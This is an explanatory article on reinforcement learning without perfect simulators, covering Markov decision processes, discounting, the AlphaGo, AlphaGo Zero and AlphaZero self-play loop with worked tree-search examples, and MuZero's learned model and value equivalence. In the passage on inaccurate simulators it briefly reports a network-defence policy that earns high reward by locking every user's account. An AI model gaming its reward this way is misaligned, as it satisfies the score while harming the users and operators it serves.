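# AlphaGo, MuZero and reinforcement learning without a perfect simulator

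## Perfect simulators and why reinforcement learning has depended on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Its best-known successes came in board games. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, defeated human champions at Go, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves. All three used a perfect simulator, which is software that returns the exact result of any move, as often as needed and with very little computation. Most practical problems have no such simulator. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, planned its moves without one, using a model of the game it had learned, and DeepMind later used it to compress YouTube videos. Whether the same methods can run machinery or defend computer networks depends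 largely on how well they work without a perfect simulator.

### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a video encoder or a network of computers. Murphy (2024) uses a row of five squares as a first example in *Reinforcement Learning*. We can picture a robot that starts on one of the three middle squares and moves one square left or right at each step. Reaching the charging dock at the right-hand end earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Reaching the top of the staircase at the left-hand end ends the run with no reward.

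The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are left and right. A reward is the number the environment returns after each action, here 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss. In the field's best-known systems, the policy is usually a neural network. The robot must learn to go right from the reward, without being told to. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation (Ding, 2026), treats this as the central idea of the field, with the designer specifying the desired outcome through the reward and the behaviour emerging from training.

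Rewards often arrive late, so the designer also has to settle how a reward now compares with one later. The standard device is discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and the agent's objective is the expected value of the total

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the dock is worth 1 to a robot one step away, 0.9 to a robot two steps away and 0.81 to a robot three steps away. With γ = 0, moving right is better than moving left only from the square beside the dock. With γ = 1, a robot on the middle square can step left, turn round and still collect the full reward, so it gains nothing by going straight to the dock. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the run continues for another step, so γ = 0.95 suits a task that lasts around twenty steps.

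The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0.81 make up a value function: an estimate of the total future reward from each state or, in a game like Go, of the chance of winning. They obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \big( R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. (If chance plays a part, $V(s')$ becomes an average over the possible next states.) The 0.9 of the middle square is 0 for the step itself plus 0.9 times the 1 of the square beside the dock. An agent with an accurate value function need look only one step ahead, provided it knows where each action leads.

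The formal name for this arrangement is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a rule for rewards and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The next state can still be random, as in a slippery corridor where a step to the right succeeds nine times in ten.

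Suppose the robot cannot tell which square it is on, because its camera shows only "door" or "no door" and two of the squares have doors. This is partial observability, and it makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The latest observation is ambiguous, so the best policy has to take account of the history of observations. Finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, so practitioners use approximations, such as a policy that takes the last few observations as input. Card players face partial observability when they cannot see their opponents' cards, and defenders of computer networks face it too. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security, gives the example of an attacker who holds stolen credentials that the defender cannot observe.

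An agent can also learn without being able to predict where its actions lead. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every real step it moves that estimate a little way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The first time the robot reaches the dock, its estimate for going right from the neighbouring square rises. On a later run the estimate one square further back rises, and so on along the corridor. Such methods are called model-free. They learn from experience alone and usually need a great deal of it.

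The alternative is planning with a model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a model as something that mimics the behaviour of the environment, returning what would come next given a state and an action. A robot with a map of the corridor could work out the route to the dock before moving. The model may be a set of rules written by a programmer, or a neural network that has learned to predict what follows from an action, which researchers call a learned model or a world model. When *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, model-free methods led on visually complex Atari video games but lagged far behind planning methods in chess and Go, where precise lookahead decides the result.

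### What a perfect simulator provides

Chess and Go suit planning because their rules are short, public and complete, so a program can use them to work out the exact result of any move. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search used the rules to compute the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise when a game had ended. The search could misjudge which player was ahead, but not what position a sequence of moves would produce. With an imperfect model, small errors can compound from one predicted step to the next.

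A perfect simulator can also supply huge amounts of practice with little effort. Silver and Sutton (2025) recount in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Like the rules of Go, proof-checking software accepts or rejects each step by fixed criteria, and it can do so indefinitely.

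A less obvious advantage of a perfect simulator is that the learner can try any move from any position. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of access to an environment. An ordinary online learner submits a policy and sees one run from the starting point. A learner with a local simulator can also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. A learner with a generative model, also called a global simulator, can query any action in any state, visited or not. A Go program has this last and least restrictive kind of access because it can set up any position, but a driver cannot return to the moment before a skid and try the other pedal.

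Returning a simulator to earlier states has improved results in practice. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) cites Go-Explore, an algorithm that did this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires systematic exploration, and far outperformed the best online learners. The paper also counts AlphaGo and its successors as using resets, both in training and in real matches, because each search repeatedly returns to the current position to try other moves.

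*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proves that resets can greatly reduce the number of runs a learner needs to find a good policy among a set of candidates. If the learner can reset the environment, the worst-case number depends on a single measure of the candidate set, its spanning capacity. For online learners, the thesis constructs a set of candidates where the number grows faster than any polynomial in that measure. These are worst-case results, and the thesis also constructs a problem where even a learner with a global simulator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

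Finally, a perfect simulator returns an unambiguous score. The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game. Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo papers, and Sutton emphasise this point. They list the field's successes in simulators, from backgammon and poker to StarCraft II and the car-racing game Gran Turismo, and then write that agents of this type "did not leap the gap" to reality. In their account, simulated problems are closed and have one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that look ill defined. If they are right, somebody would still have to decide what counts as winning in a flawless simulation of the physical world. They propose letting agents learn in the real world from measurable signals, such as exam results, error rates or energy consumption.

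### Four ways of lacking one

Schrittwieser and colleagues close the MuZero paper with the hope that their method will carry over to real-world domains "for which there exists no perfect simulator". The phrase reads like the name of one difficulty. It covers at least four:

1. Withheld rules: the agent does not have the rules for planning, but it may practise freely on the real thing.
2. Costly practice: each attempt is expensive, slow or dangerous.
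3. An inaccurate simulator: a simulator exists, but it differs from reality.
4. An unpredictable other party: the outcome depends on somebody whose behaviour is unknown and changes.

Withheld rules are the mildest of these problems. Someone who opens an unfamiliar puzzle game on a phone, with no instructions, can lose a thousand rounds without harm and learn from every one, but can't work out beforehand what a move will do. MuZero was in this position. It could use the real game to get information about its current position, but it relied on its learned model for everything further ahead. It trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game. Half an hour of play is 108,000 frames, so this was more than ten years of non-stop play per game, which DeepMind's computers completed in twelve hours.

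A person learning to drive practices in a real car, with real consequences, for only a few dozen hours. In medicine, the consequences are more serious. Murphy describes a clinical trial as a decision problem in which the state is a set of facts about the patient and the action is the choice of treatment, so every bad action during learning affects a patient. Model-free methods perform poorly under these limits because they need so many attempts. A common response is to use the few real attempts to learn a model, then do most of the practice inside it.

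A teenager who has driven only in a video game may steer well in a real car but misjudge the braking distance on a wet road, because the game is an inaccurate simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in its simulator and in the real system, and high training scores can conceal it. McFadden and colleagues judged that 17 of the 66 security papers they reviewed had modelled the underlying task incorrectly, and that six more had minor errors. A simulator can also reward the wrong behaviour. They describe a network-defence policy that earns high rewards by locking every user's account, which no company would accept.

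Withheld rules and simulator error are related problems, because a learned model is an inaccurate simulator. But MuZero kept playing the real game throughout its training, and each new game exposed errors in its model. An agent that trains only in a faulty simulator gets no such correction until it is deployed.

The remaining difficulty is that the environment may include another agent who also adapts. A buyer at a market stall can rehearse haggling with a friend, but the seller may respond differently and will adjust to the buyer. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state then depend on the other agent's policy and shift whenever that policy changes. The best policy is therefore defined only relative to the other agent's policy. For this reason, as Ding explains, the goal with several agents is often an equilibrium and not simply the highest total reward.

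A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beating it, compared with equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each hand a third of the time, which gives an average score of zero. A player who always chooses rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so the exploitability of "always rock" is one point a round, whatever its results against other opponents.

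Progress on one of the four difficulties is weak evidence about the others. Go, chess, shogi and the 57 Atari games in the MuZero experiments all have perfect simulators. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero practise in these simulators but not use them in its search, so the experiments tested little beyond planning without the rules. A hospital or a chemical plant could not provide the ten years of play that MuZero had per game. The opponent in the board games was unusually convenient, because MuZero played both sides and, in a two-player game with nothing hidden, tree search converges in principle on the best play against any opponent. Self-play is much less dependable in games with hidden cards or strategies that beat one another in a circle, and a footnote in the paper excludes poker.

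A program can also have a perfect simulator when part of the game is hidden from it. Programs that beat professional poker players could not see their opponents' cards, but they had the exact rules of poker to plan with.

The introduction to the MuZero paper lists robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as fields that planning algorithms had yet to reach, and each presents a different obstacle. Robots wear out, so engineers often train them in simulations, which model friction and contact slightly inaccurately. Operators of industrial plants cannot let an agent learn by causing accidents. An assistant deals with a person, whose wishes are not specified by any set of rules and who may respond differently from one day to the next.

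Network defence has all four difficulties. Nobody can write down the full rules of a company's network, experiments on the live system can interrupt the business, the available simulators are heavily simplified, and the attacker changes tactics in response to the defence. McFadden and colleagues add that the defender usually sees only part of what is happening. A security agent that does well in a simulated network has therefore faced at most a simplified version of each difficulty.

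## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: self-play with exact rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> sequences of moves. For chess, they estimate 35 moves and 80 turns, which gives about 10<sup>123</sup>. No computer can search either game to the end. Chess programs look some way ahead and then estimate who is winning with a formula that experts have written and tuned. Nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go, and in 2015 the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs.

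DeepMind trained neural networks to do the estimating. It built three programs on this idea, each using less human knowledge than the one before. All three had the exact rules of the game.

### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

AlphaGo used two main networks. Its policy network gave a probability for each possible move, so the search could skip most of them. Its value network estimated which player would win from the board position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

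The researchers first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. This stage took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

The policy network then played about 1.3 million games in a day against opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions. After each batch of games, training made the moves from its wins more probable and the moves from its losses less probable. The random draw kept the network from specialising in beating its latest version. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate humans. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated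 100,000 continuations for every move and the network did not look ahead.

The value network showed why self-play needs a simulator. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a whole game provides little more than one independent example, and the human collection held only 160,000 games. The researchers therefore had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new games.

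During a match, AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, a very fast game to the end in which a much simpler policy chose the moves for both sides. A program that used both methods won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. The policy network that imitated humans guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. The researchers thought this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

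AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match. This made AlphaGo the first program to defeat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games.

AlphaGo became famous through its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won 4–1. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Lee won the fourth game, and all five games ended in resignation. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, recalls that more than 200 million people watched. He adds that professional commentators at first took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo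 needed it to win.

The version that played Lee had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. In a step towards the next program, DeepMind trained the value network on games that the whole program played, including its search, and repeated this procedure several times.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which did not train on human games. It used a single network for both policy and value. The network started with random weights, so the first games were random. Its input was the arrangement of stones, without the handcrafted features of earlier versions, and AlphaGo Zero did not use playouts.

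The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million self-play games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48.

The network had also changed, so that score does not isolate the effect of dropping human data. Silver and colleagues tested the new design separately and measured the results in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. A more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging policy and value into one network added about 600 more.

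The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training. A longer run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a stronger AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. It used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and playouts.

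AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that were new to them. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### The training loop, step by step

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's training loop with small changes. The network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. The policy $p$ gives a probability for each move. The value $v$ runs from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win.

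Before every move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree of possible futures with the current position at the root. For each move in the tree, it stores a prior $P$ (the probability the network gave that move), a visit count $N$, and an average value $Q$. The search consists of many simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. Each simulation has three steps:

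1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Evaluation: it adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves that follow.
3. Backup: it adds one to the visit count of each move along the path and includes the new value in each move's average. The sign alternates from turn to turn, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

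The score in the selection step is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where the sum counts the visits to all moves from the same position. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. Schrittwieser and colleagues give its value as 1.25, plus a term that grows very slowly with the number of visits and adds only 0.04 after 800 simulations.

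Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has made 15 visits so far. The square root of 15 is about 3.87, and with $c = 1.25$ the scores are:

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The next simulation goes to B. The network preferred A, but B has done better in the search and has had fewer visits. Suppose the simulation reaches a bad position, with a value of −0.5. B's average drops from 0.25 to 0.10 and its visit count rises to 5. Its new score is 0.35, while A's has risen slightly to 0.37, so the search returns to A. In this way the program divides its simulations among the moves without permanently ruling any out.

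After the simulations, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, written $\pi$. If moves A, B and C end with 240, 540 and 20 of the 800 visits, $\pi$ is 0.30, 0.675 and 0.025. In matches the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues had already chosen this rule for AlphaGo because a visit count is less sensitive to outliers than an average value.

The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. Every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets. The search probabilities $\pi$ are the target for the policy, and the result $z$ is the target for the value. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

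$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. Its coefficient $k$ is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero).

In the example, if the network gave the position a value of 0.25 and the player to move went on to win, the value term is (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56. The policy term is 1.02, and it would be 0.72 if the network had matched the search exactly. Training therefore raises the network's value for this position and shifts probability from A to B. The updated network guides the search in later games, and the cycle repeats.

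### Why the loop improves play

The loop works because the search plays much better than the network that guides it. With 5 seconds of search per move, the AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185. When the same network played its most probable move without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. The search is stronger because it looks at positions further ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to judge, and averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel out.

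Training the network to imitate the search stores part of that advantage in the weights. The next search in a similar position starts with most of its probability on B, so it can use its simulations to explore what happens after B. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pattern policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. Silver and colleagues describe the search as the step that improves the policy and the self-play results as the step that evaluates it.

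The network needs the game results because, if it learned only from its own estimates, those estimates could agree with each other and still be wrong about who wins. The rules give a correct result at the end of each game, and training carries that result back to earlier positions, much as the reward at the charging dock spread back along the corridor.

Tree search is guaranteed to converge on the best play only with unlimited simulations. That guarantee does not cover training a neural network on the results of limited searches, so the evidence that the loop of search and training works is experimental. AlphaGo Zero improved steadily, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research had led its designers to expect, and AlphaZero reached similar strength in every independent run.

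Self-play also supplies opponents of suitable strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses whichever moves they try, and so learns little about which were better. Two equally matched beginners each win some games, so the difference between their good and bad moves shows up in the results. When a program plays against itself or a recent version of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. Google DeepMind (2017) describes a cycle in which each round produces slightly better games, which train a more accurate network.

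An inherent weakness of self-play is that the program learns mainly about positions it chooses to reach. To counter this, AlphaGo Zero's training added randomness. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, instead of always playing the most visited one. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, so that any legal move might be tried. This made the games more varied but did not remove every weakness, and researchers later found strategies that beat very strong Go programs.

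### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some features of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change what the position means, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples. This does not work in chess or in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, because pawns in both games move only forward. Both games can also end in draws. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues stopped using symmetry and, to account for draws, had the network predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning.

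AlphaZero also simplified the training. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network was used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far. AlphaZero always generated games with its latest network. It used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule, but each game had its own network and its own training run.

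Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final account a year later in *Science*, as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The table shows the results.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
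| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | 140 million | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

The 2017 paper reported 21 million games and 34 hours of training for Go. The 2018 version changed these figures but not those for chess and shogi. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, compared the two versions on a mailing list for Go programmers and asked whether the change was a misprint.

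AlphaZero's training times were short because it ran on so much hardware. It generated its games on 5,000 TPUs and trained its networks on 16 newer ones. Generating the chess games took nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed about five years. For Go, it would have needed about 178 years.

AlphaZero's win over Stockfish at chess is more convincing in the later *Science* paper. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest, with one minute per move. For *Science*, DeepMind ran 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move, and gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship. AlphaZero also won by a wide margin against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so their computing power can't be compared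 exactly. However, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

In the Go match, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 700,000 steps, the same number as AlphaZero, rather than the 3.1 million steps of the 40-day run. The result shows that AlphaZero could stop using board symmetry without losing strength, but not that it was stronger than the best AlphaGo Zero.

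### Where the rules enter

DeepMind described these programs as starting with no knowledge except the rules. Silver and colleagues listed exactly what AlphaGo Zero used, and Silver and colleagues did the same for AlphaZero. The search relies on the exact rules in the three ways described earlier:

1. Legal moves: in chess, the network's output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and only about 35 are legal in a typical position. The program sets the probability of the others to zero and rescales the rest.
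2. Next positions: the rules supply the exact position after each move in a simulation.
3. Endings and scores: when a simulation reaches the end of a game, the exact result replaces the network's estimate. At the end of a self-play game, the result becomes the training target $z$.

The rules also mattered in smaller ways. They influenced how the program encodes a position. For example, the chess encoding records whether a player may still castle. The amount of exploration noise depended on the typical number of legal moves.

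MCTS calls the simulator very often. If the games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run lasted around 150 moves, the program ran more than a trillion simulations, and nearly every one needed the rules to compute a new position. This was practical only because applying the rules of Go takes very little computation. MuZero later showed that a learned model could replace the rules inside the search tree.

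Even in Go, the designers had to make the scoring exact. Human players usually stop when they agree on who controls which area, and the ordinary scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the borders are settled. A program that starts with random moves produces many such unsettled games. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position, though its matches used Chinese rules. The researchers also ended any game that reached 722 moves.

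The loop depends on properties of the games, which Silver and colleagues describe as two-player, zero-sum games of perfect information whose moves have no random element. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single value serves both players with the sign reversed, and one network can play both sides. Without randomness, each move leads to only one position.

Perfect information means that both players can see the full state of the game. In Go, that state includes some history as well as the stones on the board, because the rules forbid some repetitions of earlier positions. AlphaGo Zero's input therefore included the seven previous positions. With that history, the search can always start from the exact current position, whereas a card player who cannot see the opponent's hand does not know which position to start from.

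## MuZero: planning without being told the rules

MuZero runs the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but without the rules of the game, which AlphaZero's search used in nearly every simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues described MuZero in a 2019 preprint, and *Nature* published the final version in December 2020. Its neural network is trained to predict only what the search needs: the reward for an action, the value of a situation and a policy for the next action.

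Most earlier programs that learned a model of a video game tried to reconstruct the screen. Planning with such a model takes a lot of computation, and much of what the model learns to draw has no effect on the score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, use the weather to illustrate the alternative. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know that it will keep them dry, but doesn't need to model where the raindrops fall.

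The idea had precursors, including the predictron, which learned a model that predicted values but ignored actions. Value prediction networks added actions but did not learn a policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard them as perhaps the closest relative of MuZero.

### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. A hidden state is a block of numbers inside the network.
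- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

AlphaZero's network did the same job as $f$, but took a real board position as input. In MuZero, $h$ produces the hidden state where the search starts, and $g$ replaces the rules.

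For Atari games, the input to $h$ is the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them. The actions are included because pressing a button does not always have a visible effect. The 32 frames contain almost 900,000 numbers, and the hidden state contains about 9,000. For chess, $h$ receives the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on moves played much earlier.

### One decision

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. To choose an action, MuZero first uses $h$ to turn the recent frames into $s^0$, which becomes the root of the search tree. It then uses $f$ to get a prior probability for each of the eight actions.

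MuZero now runs 50 simulations. Each one follows the selection formula from the previous section down the tree until it reaches an action not yet tried from that point. Where AlphaZero would apply the rules to get the next position, MuZero runs $g$ once to get a predicted reward and a new hidden state, then runs $f$ once on that state to get its policy and value. It stores the results in the tree so later simulations on the same path can look them up.

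Two parts of the search had to change for Atari. Board games have a single result at the end, but Ms. Pac-Man awards points throughout, so the backup step adds the discounted rewards along the way to the discounted value at the end of the path. Atari scores also have no fixed range, which would upset the balance between $Q$ and the exploration bonus, so MuZero rescales $Q$ using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. If these are 20 and 60, an action with an average value of 50 counts as 0.75.

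After the last simulation, MuZero draws an action at random, favouring those with the most visits, and plays it in the real game. The game returns new frames and any points scored. MuZero saves these for training, along with the visit probabilities $\pi$ and the search's estimate of the root's value, $\nu$.

### One training update

A training update starts from a moment $t$ in a saved game and the five real actions that followed it. The function $h$ turns the frames up to $t$ into $s^0$, and $f$ predicts a policy and a value from it. Next, $g$ takes $s^0$ and the first real action and returns a reward and $s^1$, from which $f$ makes its next predictions. This process, called unrolling the model, continues until $g$ has processed all five actions. Because $h$ receives no frames from after $t$, the hidden state must carry forward everything the later predictions require.

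The saved game provides a target for each prediction, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_{t+k}$ is the search's policy $k$ steps later, $u_{t+k}$ is the reward the game gave, and $z_{t+k}$ is the value target. The functions $l^p$, $l^v$ and $l^r$ measure the errors in policy, value and reward, and the last term keeps the weights small, as in AlphaZero. There are six policy errors, six value errors and five reward errors, because $g$ predicts no reward at step 0. Training adjusts $h$, $g$ and $f$ together, so a wrong reward prediction at step 5 can change how $h$ encodes the original frames.

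The value target needs more explanation. In board games it is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last half an hour, so MuZero adds up the real rewards over the next $n$ steps and uses the search's estimate for everything after that:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Using an estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. Suppose that $n$ is 3, the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the search at the third step estimated a value of 5. The target is then

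$$z_t = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 5 = 1 + 0 + 1.62 + 3.645 \approx 6.27$$

The real rewards contribute 2.62 and the estimate contributes the rest. In the Atari experiments, $n$ was 10 and the discount factor was 0.997, so the estimate kept 97% of its weight. Atari scores run from a few points to more than a million, so MuZero compresses them before training, turning a value of 10,000 into about 109.

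### Why the hidden state need not resemble the game

The loss has no term that compares a hidden state with a board or a screen. Two very different hidden states are equally good if they lead to the same predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the underlying property value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions from the same real starting point should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment.

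If we add a randomly flickering lamp to the robot's corridor, a model that predicts camera images has to represent the lamp, even though it has nothing to do with reaching the dock. A value-equivalent model can ignore the lamp and track only the five squares.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

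$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[ r(s,a) + \gamma v(s') \big],$$

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted number at the next state, when $\pi$ chooses the action. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. If they include every policy and every function, only an exact copy of the environment qualifies, because one of the functions is "1 if the lamp is on, 0 if it is off". With smaller sets, a model can leave out the lamp. This freedom matters most for models too small to represent everything. When Grimm and colleagues limited model size in several small test problems, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict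 the next state, especially under the tightest limits.

A model can be badly wrong about how the environment behaves and still give the right values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model match the true value functions of policies. In one model trained on a grid of four connected rooms, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy had the same value in the model as in the grid. The paper also proves that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment.

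MuZero does not meet the condition of that proof. With some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues showed that MuZero's loss limits the model's error only for the agent's current policy. But planning means considering behaviour that differs from that policy, and the limit does not apply there. When they added a loss term for the values of the agent's past policies, the median Atari score improved slightly.

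MuZero, published in *Nature*, has influenced much later work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it with showing that a model can be useful without predicting pixels, and lists later versions for random environments, complicated sets of actions and learning from recorded data.

### Results in Go, chess and shogi

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it used a smaller network for each position in the search tree. The researchers suggest that the hidden states save computation, because $g$ can build on the analysis stored in the previous hidden state, whereas AlphaZero analyses every new board from the beginning.

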